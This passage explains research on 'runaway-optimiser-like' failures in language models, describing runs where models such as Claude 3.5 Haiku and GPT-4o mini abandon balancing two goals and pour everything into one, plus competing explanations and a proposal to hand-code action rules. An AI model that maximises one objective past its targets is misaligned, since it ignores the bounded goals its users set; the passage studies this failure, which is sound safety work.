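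Another task had no upper targets. At each step, the model divided ten units between two goals. Each extra unit of a goal was worth less than the one before, so the model did better by balancing them. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku had totals of 176 and 154 after ten steps, then put everything into the first goal and finished with 1,076 and 154. A hint about the need for balance helped a great deal but didn't always work. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini finished with 125 and 1,105.

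Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong. They suggest that the models may fall back on maximizing when confused. Another of their explanations is that the models may have been copying their own recent actions. The steady increases of 5 units fit copying better, because a maximizing agent would have no reason to increase the amount so slowly. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

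Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate the failures and gave no overall failure rates. Some runs went well to the end, and current models are far more capable and may do better. Still, a simple program can easily do the task with two targets by adding whatever is missing and otherwise doing nothing. It doesn't copy earlier patterns or add to a quantity that is already above its target. Heitzig and colleagues assume that designers will have to write the rule for choosing actions into an agent's program, because a rule learned in training could turn out to maximize.
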